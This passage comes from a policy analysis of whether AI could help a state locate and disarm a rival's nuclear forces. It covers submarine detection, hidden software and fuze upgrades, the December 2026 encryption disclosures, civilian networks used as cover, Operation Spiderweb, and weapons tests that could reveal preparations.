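If "dozens" means 50, each Ghost Shark costs about A$34 million, including support and further development. At that price, the 3,100 vehicles for a one-day search would cost about A$105 billion, and 135,000 would cost A$4.6 trillion. If AI cut costs tenfold, a superpower could afford the smaller fleet. The larger one would still cost about A$460 billion, and crews would have to maintain it. Simpler vehicles that carried only sensors would be cheaper.

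Britain is planning Atlantic Bastion, a network of sensors, uncrewed vessels, ships and aircraft for the North Atlantic. It began in December 2025 with £4 million for 20 companies and a promise of £35 million within a year for the best ideas (Willett, 2025, *UK takes further programme steps on 'Atlantic Bastion' ASW concept*). The head of the navy promised that the first sensors would be in the water in 2026 (UK Defence Journal, 2025, *Royal Navy set to debut autonomous ships and fighter drones*). Companies demonstrated equipment to the navy in April 2026 (Royal Navy, 2026).

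That month the defence ministry was weeks away from choosing a company to own and run the first stage, Atlantic Net, according to Janes (2026). Five groups were still competing, from 26 suitable proposals. The government's defence investment plan of June 2026 added £1.5 billion over four years, and Naval News' *UK DIP Details Platform Types to Underpin Royal Navy Hybrid Force Structure* gives 2026–27 as the date for deploying the first stage's sensors. Atlantic Net will cover the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which Russian submarines must pass through to reach the Atlantic. Those that carry nuclear missiles, however, can stay in the Barents Sea, far from the gap.

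China completed a fibre-optic listening array on the seabed in 2010, and in 2017 its state media announced a plan to spend about $300 million over five years on a network in the South and East China Seas. In *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a wider plan with five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space. China also displayed two very large underwater vehicles at a parade in September 2025.

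It is unclear how much of this equipment works. Horowitz (2026) testified to a US congressional commission that conclusions about the Chinese vehicles and sensors are tentative because little information is public. The seabed networks off China's coast would mostly help protect Chinese submarines from American ones. To threaten American missile submarines, China would have to extend its sensors across much of the Pacific and into the Atlantic.

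### Whether submarines will stay hidden

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation "over the next 20 years and beyond." His two main reasons are that searching for submarines is uncertain and that new sensors and vehicles are easier to install, supply and repair near home, so they will protect a state's own submarines before they threaten a distant rival's. He is more confident about American submarines than Chinese ones, whose safety depends partly on how many attack submarines the United States is willing to commit to following them.

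*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examines AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and reaches a similar conclusion. According to Sanchez, only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and it does so gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Others expect the sea to become transparent sooner. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), a report from the Australian National University, warned that hiding from new sensors might become impossible, probably by the 2050s. David Stupples, a professor of electronic systems, says this could happen as early as the mid-2030s, according to Asia Times. The same article describes Chinese claims that a new detection system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, replied that this would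 take many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the sounds of particular submarines.

Pimpale accepts much of Stefanick's account of present technology and agrees that no single sensor will be decisive. They disagree largely about how big a lead one side would have. Stefanick expects sensors to improve in parallel on both sides, whereas Pimpale imagines one side using AI to get many years ahead. Stefanick's 20-year figure is therefore weak evidence about a race in which one side has such a large lead.

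Pimpale thinks a new class of submarine would take five to seven years even if AI did nearly all the design work, compared with two to four years for a surveillance system. That gap could leave the defender's submarines vulnerable for a time. The defender could respond before new submarines are ready, for example by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia is developing Surrogat, an underwater vehicle that imitates a submarine and has a stated range of 1,400 kilometres.

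Pimpale also argues that an attacker with good enough missile defences could miss a boat or two. This would make the undersea task easier but require a larger interceptor network, since even CBO's design could stop only half of one American boat's missiles at once.

More exotic sensors would change the estimates if they worked. Magnetic detectors normally sense a submarine within about a kilometre, and some developers claim 6 kilometres for new quantum versions. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a sixfold increase in range requires a detector 216 times as sensitive. Stefanick points out that decoys would also easily fool a detector that sensitive.

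Pimpale has some hope of detecting submarines by the neutrinos their reactors inevitably emit, because physicists recently detected neutrinos with only three kilograms of material. That detector stood about 20 metres from the core of a large power reactor. At 10 kilometres, it would receive about 250,000 times fewer neutrinos, even from a reactor of the same size.

### What AI could speed up

The clearest gains are in autonomy. A vehicle far from base has to avoid reefs and fishing nets, allow for currents and decide whether a faint sound deserves a closer look. Attack submarine crews do this now, and Stefanick expects machines to need a long time to match them. AI agents have improved quickly since that analysis, so the software may mature faster than Stefanick expected. Engineers would still have to fit it onto a small, low-power computer and test it at sea.

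AI should also improve sensor fusion, the combining of weak signals from many instruments. Better software can recognise a submarine's sound in more background noise and discard more false contacts, but it cannot recover a signal that noise has completely masked. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that, above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system loses its targets even with unlimited computing power. The best results so far come from combining neural networks with models of ocean physics. Training them requires recordings of the rival's submarines in many conditions, while the defender can record its own boats at any time.

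Communication limits how much fusion can help. The most sensitive way to detect a submarine is to combine raw data from several sensors, but underwater links carry very little data. Each vehicle can instead process its own recordings and send only a short contact report, but this loses the faintest signals. A vehicle can also surface to use a satellite, but radar may then detect it.

Power is even harder to improve with software. Batteries run down and diesel engines are noisy. Pimpale suggests small nuclear reactors, which might take a year or more to develop. Stefanick thinks a vehicle with a reactor would need so much quieting equipment that it would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine. Uncrewed surface vessels avoid much of the problem because they can burn fuel and use satellite links freely. An article published by City St George's, a London university, puts them at the centre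 of future submarine hunting. But they are easy to see, and a rival could sink them near its coast.

The attacker cannot design its way into defended waters either. Russia and China can use aircraft, mines and loud active sonar near their own bases. The longer a vehicle searches there, the likelier it is that the defender finds it. If the defender's sensors find intruders at an average rate $a$ and an intruder finds submarines at a rate $b$, the chance that the defender succeeds first is

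$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

With enough sensors to make $a$ nine times $b$, the defender wins that race 90% of the time. If it lost vehicles, it would also learn that somebody was hunting its submarines.

These limits matter even for the smaller fleet of 3,100 vehicles. Ghost Shark took a little over three years to go from first agreement to production order. Building a factory might take another six months to two years, and filling the order at 1,000 vehicles a year would take about three more, for a total of roughly seven to eight and a half years. If AI halved the development time and the attacker built three factories at once, the total would fall to between three and five years, which overlaps with Pimpale's estimate. A fleet that size could search only one Russian or Chinese patrol area. The same three factories would need about ten years to build enough vehicles to search the American area.

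## Visible hardware and invisible software upgrades

An underwater fleet big enough to search a patrol area would need factories, piers and support ships that a rival could photograph, while better software for analysing sonar recordings would need none of these, and a rival might never learn of it. The amount of warning therefore depends on how much of a buildup is new equipment and how much is better use of equipment the attacker already has.

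Hardware here means anything an outsider can photograph or count, such as satellites and submarines. Software upgrades change only what existing equipment can do. "Software" is a loose label because it also covers small parts hidden inside a weapon and newly discovered weaknesses in a rival's codes.

Winter-Levy's example in the 80,000 Hours interview is intelligence processing. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. It also has plenty of pictures of Chinese mobile launchers, because China parades them through Beijing. Engineers could train software on those pictures and run it on the data already coming in. China might not learn that its launchers had become easier to find. Filling the oceans with sensors, by contrast, would give rivals more time to respond, because they could see the work.

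If nobody detects an upgrade, the rival has no warning time, however fast it could have responded. Slow testing by the attacker's armed forces helps the rival only if the rival is improving its defences anyway.

### A fuze that made existing warheads deadlier

In 2009 the US Navy began receiving a new fuze, the device that sets off a warhead, for the W76, the most common warhead on its submarines. In *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*, Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017) argued that the new fuze roughly tripled the killing power of the American missile force. The navy added no missiles and did not make the existing ones more accurate.

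To destroy the hardest Russian silos, a 100-kiloton warhead has to explode inside a dome-shaped space that reaches about 100 metres from the silo along the ground. The old fuze set off the warhead at a fixed height, and only about half the warheads exploded inside the dome. Some flew through it and exploded beyond it.

The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude while it is still 60 to 80 kilometres up. If the warhead is higher than planned, it would land beyond the silo, so the fuze sets it off earlier, as it passes through the dome. Planners also aim slightly beyond the silo, which turns most misses into overshoots that the fuze can correct. Together these changes raise the chance of destroying the silo to about 86%.

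Russia had 136 missiles in silos at the time. If an attacker aims two warheads at each silo and the misses are independent, the expected number of survivors is

$$136 \times (1-0.50)^2 = 34$$

with the old fuze, and

$$136 \times (1-0.86)^2 \approx 3$$

with the new one. Both attacks use 272 warheads, so an observer who only counted warheads would see no difference. The share of American submarine warheads able to destroy such silos rose from about 20% to all of them.

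Russia could still save its silo missiles by launching them on warning, though Kristensen and colleagues estimated that it would have 15 minutes or less to decide. The fuze doesn't help find missile trucks or submarines, but it frees other warheads for use against them.

The upgrade was slow and partly public. A government study discussed the idea in 1994. In April 1997 Rear Admiral George Nanos, who ran the navy's missile programme, said publicly that a modified fuze would let the W76 meet the requirement for destroying hard targets. The formal project began in 1998, the first refitted warhead reached the navy in February 2009, and production was about three-quarters complete by the end of 2016.

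Russian analysts therefore had a public clue nearly twelve years before the first delivery. But the US government presented the programme as a way to keep old warheads safe and reliable, and Kristensen and colleagues think policymakers outside the government completely missed its importance. AI could speed up the design of a part like this, although technicians would still have to refit every warhead. An upgrade that needed only new code could spread through a force much faster.

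### How the US Navy followed Soviet missile submarines

Moscow largely knew what equipment the United States used to track Soviet submarines, but not how well it worked. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* describes how the seabed listening network gave a submarine's rough position, and a quiet American attack submarine waited for it at a chokepoint such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The American boat then followed it, sometimes for the whole patrol. If the American boat lost contact, the seabed network and patrol aircraft could often find the Soviet boat again.

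American submarines secretly followed other submarines so often that they collided with them at least three times in 1970 alone. Outside experts were much more doubtful. The physicist Richard Garwin thought it "inconceivable" that a navy could secretly follow a whole fleet for long. He may have been right, though American crews often managed it with single boats.

Washington kept its success at tracking Soviet submarines secret because it feared that the Soviet Union would build quieter ones. John Walker's spy ring gave the secret away. Walker, a navy communications specialist, sold classified material to Moscow from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. Quieter Soviet attack submarines entered service in the late 1970s, so the response took about ten years from the start of his spying. The United States then needed years to recover some of its tracking ability, according to *Invisible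 Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017).

It is hard to say how much of the Soviet response was due to Walker. Holmes (2020) notes in *Article Review 145* that pulling missile submarines back to waters near home suited a Soviet preference for defence, so the Soviets might have done it without any leak.

The tracking record also falls well short of showing a disarming capability. Winter-Levy thinks the United States was never in a position to destroy the entire Soviet force, and *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* takes no position on whether an attack would have worked. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises that paper's evidence but expects critics to object to its frequent use of words like "likely" and "could have" to describe American capabilities.

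The arms agreements of the 1970s limited the number of weapons but not their quality, and the United States kept improving its accuracy and tracking. Soviet leaders noticed the general trend, and by the early 1980s they increasingly feared that American strikes could neutralise their deterrent, according to an article in War on the Rocks. A state can thus become alarmed by invisible upgrades without knowing exactly what they are, though it may then overestimate them.

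### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

Encryption protects messages with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

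The next day, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). On 5 December two leading AI companies, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, announced that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the encryption's underlying mathematics, so they have existed as long as the encryption has. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

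Finding these weaknesses required no new satellite, ship or missile. A government that found them could have kept them secret, and its rivals, with no new hardware to photograph, might have gone on using the weak encryption for years.

The response began almost as soon as the companies disclosed the problem. Eight large technology companies backed the faster move on the day of the government's warning, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadline up from several years away to the first half of 2027. They could plan to finish within about seven months because replacement standards already existed. But the switch cannot protect old messages, which a state could still decode later if it had recorded them.

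It is unclear how much such a discovery would help with a disarming strike. Decoded messages might show where launchers hide or when submarines leave port, but they would not locate a submarine that is not transmitting. Winter-Levy expects nuclear command systems to be among a state's best-protected networks, with backups that use different software. Since the companies have not named the algorithms, outsiders cannot tell whether any nuclear command system relied on them.

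### When states reveal what they can do

Unlike a tank, a secret way into an enemy's computers may stop working the same day the enemy learns about it. Green and Long argue that this gives governments a difficult choice, because a secret capability cannot deter anyone, but revealing it lets the rival develop countermeasures. Merely claiming to have it may not help, because the rival may not believe the claim.

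They suggest that a government deciding whether to reveal a capability should consider how unusual it is and how easily the rival could counter it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a way to disrupt Soviet command systems, called CANOPY WING. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weakness fairly easily, so secrecy made sense. In 1983, Washington revealed recordings of Soviet air-defence radio traffic after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Other sources could provide similar intelligence, and changing the Soviet radio system would have been slow and expensive.

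A government can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft existed but apparently fed it false technical details. In 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft.

Green and Long's later paper, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability if others could duplicate it and the rival may struggle to respond. The encryption discovery meets the first condition, since two companies made it separately. But the companies disclosed it to help defenders repair their systems, not to deter a rival. They revealed only that the weaknesses existed, much as the United States had done with stealth. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had given details of two other attacks, neither of which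 affected systems in use.

Secrecy also hampers the attacker. Green and Long describe war games in which participants never learned what the secret weapons were but had to assume they would work. Very few officials know about all of a government's secret programmes, so combining them in one plan is hard. Holmes adds that a weapon may perform badly if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. This is a serious problem for a disarming strike, in which everything must work the first time, and practising would risk exposing the upgrade.

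### Pimpale's open and covert paths

Pimpale describes a similar choice for the whole buildup. On the covert path, the attacker hides its preparations until a surprise strike. The rival has less chance to prepare, and the attacker can use methods it could never admit to, such as putting nuclear weapons in orbit disguised as a data centre, which would break the Outer Space Treaty. But one successful spy could ruin the plan, and the attacker gains nothing unless it fights a nuclear war.

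On the open path, the attacker builds in plain view and hopes its rival will give in, so spies are much less of a danger. The rival can work on countermeasures. Pimpale accepts that these are usually easier to develop than missile defences, but expects the side with better AI to adapt faster.

A covert buildup becomes much riskier the longer it takes. If a programme has a 10% chance of exposure each year, it has a 59% chance of staying secret for five years. If the attacker needs three such programmes and their risks are independent, the chance that all three stay secret that long is 21%. A software project that takes a small team a few months would be much easier to hide.

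An attacker on the open path has the opposite difficulty with software. It could prove that it can find a rival's submarines by announcing their positions, but the rival would move them and try to learn how they were found. Interceptors are more useful for coercion because they still work after the rival has counted them. An attacker might therefore build its hardware openly, describe it as defensive and keep quiet about how well its software works. Its rivals would see the equipment but could easily underestimate what it can do.

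### How far invisible upgrades could go

The parts of a disarming force differ greatly in how much they reveal.

| Part of the force | Visibility | What a rival could see | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and orbiting interceptors | Visible | Launches, orbits and numbers | Performance and true purpose |
| Undersea sensors and vehicles | Partly visible | Factories, bases and support ships | Positions and detection range |
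| Missiles and warheads | Partly visible | Numbers of missiles and submarines | Accuracy and fuzes |
| Image and sonar analysis | Invisible | Very little | How easily the attacker can find its forces |
| Codebreaking and access to computers | Invisible | Nothing before a leak or an attack | Which of its systems are exposed |

Software could do a good deal against mobile launchers. With 26 radar satellites passing every 30 minutes on average, a moving truck could be anywhere in about 1,260 square kilometres by the next pass. Software cannot make the satellite arrive sooner, but it might predict the truck's route from the roads and the crew's habits. If it ruled out 90% of the area, 126 square kilometres would remain. The search area shrinks with the square of the number of satellites, so achieving the same reduction with hardware would take

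$$26 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 82$$

satellites. Software would thus do the work of 56 extra satellites without a single launch, at least until the crews started driving less predictably.

Finding submarines depends more on having sensors in the right place. If sound weakens with the square of distance, doubling a sensor's range requires software that can pick out a signal a quarter as strong. Doubling the most optimistic range for a seabed array, from 63 to 126 kilometres, would cut the number of arrays needed to cover a Russian or Chinese patrol area from about 240 to 60. The attacker would still have to lay those 60 arrays in waters its rival watches closely.

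Missile defence leaves the least room for invisible gains. If better software raised each American interceptor's chance of a hit from 55% to 80%, two shots at each warhead would protect as well as four do now, and the 44 interceptors would cover 22 warheads instead of 11. Even perfect interceptors could stop only 44 warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimated that Russia's 11 missile submarines could in theory carry 768 warheads, or about 70 per boat, so one fully loaded submarine could overwhelm even perfect interceptors.

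Software alone is therefore very unlikely to disarm Russia or the United States. It could be more dangerous to a country with a small arsenal, because the attacker would have fewer weapons to find and fewer surviving ones to intercept. For a large nuclear power, the greater danger is a software upgrade that comes after the attacker has built the satellites, undersea sensors and interceptors. By then most of the visible work would be over, so a rival that waited for proof that the system worked could lose the years of warning it had gained from seeing the hardware built.

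## Civilian infrastructure as cover

A rival may see new hardware and mistake it for something harmless. Companies already build satellites, seabed cables and drones in large numbers for civilian customers, so an attacker could expand a commercial network and secretly use part of it for military work. The rival would detect the construction on time but might not understand its purpose until most of the warning time had passed.

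### What makes a technology easy to monitor

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask why states have limited some weapons by treaty but not others. They rate each technology on two scales.

The first is distinguishability, which here means how easily an observer can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. It is high if the two differ in appearance, development and deployment, and if converting one into the other takes a long time.

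The second is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Wide use makes inspections risky for the host country. Foreigners who visit a drone factory may learn about many of the country's other weapons and its trade secrets, while a visit to a nuclear power plant reveals little about its army.

States can most easily agree to limit a technology when its military and civilian versions look different and it has few uses. When the versions look alike and the technology has many uses, states need inspections but consider them too risky to allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". They studied 24 technologies and placed spacecraft since 1970 and drones since 2006 in this zone. Governments considered new limits on both but never agreed on any.

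The military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. Washington wanted to inspect both, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from open pads. American intelligence could tell them apart, so negotiators stopped demanding inspections and reached agreements.

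In 1982 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to use its Mir space station as cover for military research, including research into finding submarines.

The difficulty of telling military from civilian infrastructure is a bigger problem for arms control than for a rival's defence planners. A government can start building decoys if it merely suspects that a commercial network has a military purpose, but to enforce a treaty it has to prove a violation, which requires much stronger evidence.

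Vaynman and Volpe left out equipment that merely supports weapons, though they expect most of it to rate as hard to distinguish and widely used. The table extends their two scales to five systems that could help an attacker find or reach nuclear forces.

| System | Visible difference between civilian and military use | Breadth of use |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband satellites | Small, mostly in the equipment on board | Wide |
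| Commercial radar satellites | Almost none, since the same image serves both | Fairly narrow |
| Fibre-optic seabed cables | None from outside | Wide |
| Ocean-research sensors | Small | Narrow |
| Drone factories | Small for light drones, larger for heavy armed ones | Wide |

Inspections would be most practical for research sensors and radar satellites, because inspectors would see little else of value.

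### Satellites

The military use of broadband satellites is partly public. *Starlink Militarization and Its Impact on Global Strategic Stability*, a paper by two researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology that CSIS translated, lists many examples. The US Army agreed in 2020 to test Starlink for carrying its data. SpaceX won a $149 million contract for four satellites with infrared sensors that detect missile launches. In 2022 it introduced Starshield, a version of Starlink for governments that can carry a customer's own equipment. The National Reconnaissance Office's new spy satellites use Starlink technology.

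The Chinese researchers go further and write that Starshield can carry weapons and that Starlink will be able to intercept intercontinental missiles. These claims are conjecture, and Space Insider's *RAND Analysts*, which summarises a study by the research organisation RAND, notes that there is little open evidence for some of the features Chinese writers attribute to the network.

Several signs would help expose a hidden radar or interceptor. A radar satellite needs a large antenna and a lot of power, and it has to send pulses towards the ground it is imaging, where the rival's receivers can pick them up. An interceptor is heavy, and observers can estimate a satellite's maximum weight by dividing what the rocket can lift by the number of satellites it releases. Broadband satellites that only listened for a rival's radio signals would be much harder to recognise, because ordinary broadband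 satellites also carry sensitive receivers.

Governments can buy images from commercial radar satellites, so they don't need to disguise those satellites. China describes its high-orbit radar satellite Ludi Tance-4 as a tool for land surveys and disaster monitoring. RAND analysts think that it and an optical satellite, Yaogan-41, may be able to track aircraft carriers, and that the Chinese military probably relies on them for this.

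Nobody has shown that a company is secretly building a radar network to track mobile launchers. The size of such a network would itself be suspicious, because few commercial customers would pay for the hundreds of satellites needed to watch remote Russian or Chinese roads every minute. Unusual orbits that gave more coverage of missile bases would also be suspicious.

### Cables and research sensors

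An ordinary fibre-optic cable can also work as a line of microphones. A machine on shore sends laser pulses into the fibre, and tiny flaws in the glass scatter some of the light back. Vibration slightly stretches the fibre and changes the returning light. The delay $t$ gives the distance $d$ to the disturbance:

$$d = \frac{vt}{2}$$

Light travels through the glass at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal from 50 kilometres away returns after half a millisecond. With a measuring point every ten metres, 100 kilometres of cable has 10,000 points.

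Scientists have used seabed cables in this way to record earthquakes, ships and whales. The idea that a commercial cable could detect a quiet missile submarine at a useful distance is conjecture. Burial and armour muffle the sound, and the method usually works only over the first 100 kilometres or so, because the amplifiers on longer cables block the returning light. If a cable could detect submarines up to five kilometres away on either side of that stretch, it would cover about 1,000 square kilometres. Covering a Russian or Chinese patrol area would take about 3,000 cables.

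The equipment that turns an undersea cable into a sensor sits inside a shore building, so a rival could not photograph the conversion. But cable routes are mostly public, and it would be hard to explain a new cable that ran through a submarine patrol area and had no cities to connect. Several foreign companies often share ownership of a cable, so more people could notice new equipment.

Ocean-research sensors are useful to navies even when they don't detect submarines. About 4,000 drifting floats in the international Argo programme measure temperature and salinity, which affect how sound travels, and publish the results. Some research stations also have underwater microphones. The overlap between research and military use is already official in Canada, where the Pacific observatory lets the navy withhold recordings that might reveal military activity. Chinese state media also presented the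 seabed network announced in 2017 as ocean science.

It is less clear whether any navy uses research sensors to guide submarine hunters. Signs of this would include sudden gaps in published data and clusters of instruments near a rival's submarine bases. Outsiders also sometimes find lost instruments. In 2020 an Indonesian fisherman caught an underwater glider that closely resembled a Chinese research model.

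### Drone factories and the attack of June 2025

Small military drones use much the same parts and assembly methods as civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe (in Kreps and colleagues) argue that AI will make conversion to military use even faster, perhaps taking hours instead of months, because engineers can retrain the software for a new task. That estimate fits software better than hardware. A delivery drone still needs a warhead and a fuze, and a vehicle that inspects pipelines needs quieter propulsion and better microphones before it can follow a submarine. Orders for those parts could expose a converted factory, as could making far more underwater vehicles than survey companies could use.

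Ukraine has shown that a state can bring small drones close to strategic targets undetected. On 1 June 2025, its security service launched them from trucks near Russian bomber bases. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), agents smuggled drones and explosives into Russia and assembled wooden containers there with remotely opened roofs. Trucks then carried 117 drones towards five airfields. The drones' software could send data over mobile-phone networks, so the pilots may have been in Ukraine. Janes quotes President Zelensky as saying the planning took "a year, six months, and nine days."

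The Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025* claims 41 destroyed aircraft. Janes compared video with satellite images and confirmed 12 destroyed: seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a transport plane. It also confirmed damage to two other aircraft and found possible damage to eight more. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) gives the same count of destroyed aircraft and reports that American officials believed the number was around ten.

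Janes counted 129 Russian bombers of the three main types before the attack, so Ukraine destroyed about 9% of them. The Insider estimates that up to 15% were out of service, at least temporarily. Experts cited in CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* put the share as high as 70%, but that includes damaged aircraft and is a share of operational bombers only.

After the attack, a commercial radar image of Belaya airbase suggested that Ukraine had destroyed or damaged at least four Tu-95MS bombers. The image was not detailed enough to confirm their condition, according to TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault*. A later optical image showed the wrecks of three.

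### Why trucks could not disarm Russia

Parked bombers are the easiest part of a nuclear force to destroy, but they are also the smallest part of Russia's. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* puts them at about 10% of deployed strategic delivery vehicles. The seven Tu-95MS bombers were about 1% of the 540 launchers Russia last declared, in 2022. A small drone's warhead cannot break open a missile silo, and trucks cannot carry drones close to a submarine at sea.

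Mobile launchers in their garages are more exposed. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Imposing Costs in the Indo-Pacific* reports that in 2021 analysts writing in the Chinese military's newspaper proposed using drone swarms against them, though other Chinese academics thought the launchers' remote locations would limit the method. Israel used a similar method in June 2025. After years of intelligence work, it combined drones smuggled into Iran with air strikes and claimed to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, a third of Iran's force, which would leave about 240. CSIS's analysis concludes that limiting the damage from a nuclear rival would remain very difficult.

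More raids would also mean more chances of failure. The strike on a fifth Russian base, Ukrainka, failed because the munitions exploded on the way. Five raids are too few to give a reliable success rate, but if each raid had an 80% chance of success and a disarming attack needed twenty, the chance that all twenty would succeed would be about 1%. Each raid would need its own agents, trucks and explosives, and the discovery of one raid could alert the target to the rest.

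A surprise like Operation Spiderweb is also hard to repeat. Kristensen and colleagues report that Russia has since moved most of its Tu-95s to Ukrainka and dispersed its Tu-160s. An official at US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, called the attack "utterly eye-opening" in the Washington Examiner's *STRATCOM official calls Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb ‘utterly eye-opening’* (2026).

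Smuggled drones could still support a larger attack by destroying bombers or warning radars in its first minutes. Satellites would give little warning of that part of the plan, so police, customs officers and counterintelligence services would have to discover it, but in Russia they failed to do so for 18 months.

### Who would notice

Military work is hard to hide in a commercial network. Customers notice when a service gets worse, so a company that diverted satellites to military work would need spare ones. Regulators ask about orbits and frequencies, and investors ask why a company is spending so much on capacity it doesn't sell. Starlink has more than 140 first-tier suppliers, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *From lasers to attack satellites*. Any of them might notice an order for an unusual part.

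Even a secretive state can fail to keep its suppliers' documents secret. In May 2025, journalists at Danwatch and Der Spiegel revealed they had collected two million documents from a public Russian procurement site. Liang reports that these included blueprints for missile silos and bunkers. Russia had opened a separate portal for sensitive documents in 2020, but contractors were still using the public one in September 2024.

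These watchers are less useful when they answer to the attacker. A government can give staff security clearances, exempt a project from normal licensing and pay for the spare capacity directly. SpaceX's 2021 contract for spy satellites became public only in 2024. Chinese companies face less scrutiny from independent journalists and investors, although foreign customers for Chinese satellite internet could provide some.

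Rivals may not need a leak to suspect a civilian satellite network, because they already treat the best-known one, Starlink, as military. An Associated Press review in Fortune (2025) found dozens of papers in which Chinese researchers explored ways to hunt and destroy Starlink satellites. *PLA Perceptions of and Reactions to U.S. Military Activities* (Smith and Garafola, 2025), a RAND study drawing on more than 120 Chinese sources, found that Chinese military experts tend to see such networks as an application of American defence policy. It also found fears that the networks could weaken China's nuclear deterrent.

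Rivals would therefore be suspicious from the start if the United States tried to hide a tracking network inside Starlink. Cables and underwater survey vehicles attract much less attention and would probably be better cover. But analysts who already regard every Starlink satellite as a weapon may not notice when some of them actually change.

Governments can also make military systems easier to tell apart from civilian ones, as they did unintentionally when they put missiles in silos. Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading AI states and companies agree to give military systems separate hardware or technical markers that outsiders could check. The United States has done the opposite in space by basing its new spy satellites on a commercial design.

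## Tests and exercises that would reveal preparations

An attacker can hide the purpose of some satellites by placing them in a commercial network, but it still has to test whether they work. Many of the necessary tests involve firing missiles or approaching a rival's submarines.

| Trial | What or who could notice | Likely cover story |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting an interceptor at a missile | Infrared satellites, radar, radio receivers | Missile defence |
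| Hitting a satellite | The same, plus telescopes and radars that track debris | Missile defence or science |
| Following real submarines | The submarine's crew and the sensors protecting it | Routine patrols or ocean research |
| Running a large uncrewed fleet | Satellites, passing ships, underwater microphones | Naval exercise |
| Practising the orders for an attack | Radio monitoring, spies, allied officers | Annual exercise |
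| Breaking into command networks | The network's operators | None |

### Listening to missile tests

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements to the ground so engineers can tell what is happening inside it. Anyone with a suitable receiver in range can record this telemetry. If uncoded, it can reveal the missile's size and accuracy, according to a press report in the CIA's online archive.

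In the Cold War, US warships waited where Soviet test warheads were due to land. According to a crew member's account from the U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association, the crews worked out the spot from the positions of the Soviet ships sent to monitor the test. After a warning, they had 15 to 20 minutes to get into place. A tape lasted only about 15 minutes, so they couldn't start recording too early. They also hoped to pick up pieces of the warhead.

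In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to check each other's compliance with their own sensors and not to interfere with the other side's (The Space Review, *Arms control and satellites*), but they went on arguing about the encryption of missile test data. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*, an advocacy paper, says the Soviet Union encrypted more than 90% of the test data from one new missile, the SS-25. American officials also described a Soviet capsule that carried recorded data down by parachute, so the missile had less to broadcast (*Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, a press report from the late 1970s).

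The START I treaty largely settled the argument over telemetry. It required the side testing a missile to hand over tapes of all the telemetry it broadcast, with limited exceptions, according to an overview from the Federation of American Scientists. The National Cryptologic Foundation later displayed the machines Russia supplied for reading its tapes. New START, which expired in February 2026, required less. Its text, on the U.S. Department of Defense's website, excluded data from re-entry vehicles, which carry the warheads.

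Both agreements covered long-range missiles, so they gave rivals no data on interceptors or underwater vehicles. In the NRO's declassified memo *Telemetry Signal Parameters*, officials called the Soviet missile data they could collect without a treaty "adequate but not robust." A tester can therefore hide a good deal about how well a missile performed. Hiding the launch is much harder, because infrared satellites detect the engine's heat.

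### Anti-satellite tests

An attacker might want to destroy its rival's warning and communications satellites at the start of a strike. China's tests of anti-satellite weapons show how much outsiders can learn about such weapons before they are ready.

US intelligence detected the first two trials of China's SC-19 missile, in July 2005 and February 2006, according to China Economic Review's *US had advance knowledge of anti-missile test*. The first had no known target and the second passed near a satellite. In early January 2007, American analysts warned that another test was possible. On 11 January the missile hit an old Chinese weather satellite 865 kilometres up. The strike broke the satellite into 3,536 trackable pieces, according to Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). The White House confirmed the strike about a week later, as Arms Control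 Wonk's *Chinese ASAT Likely Made Massive Debris* (2007) reported.

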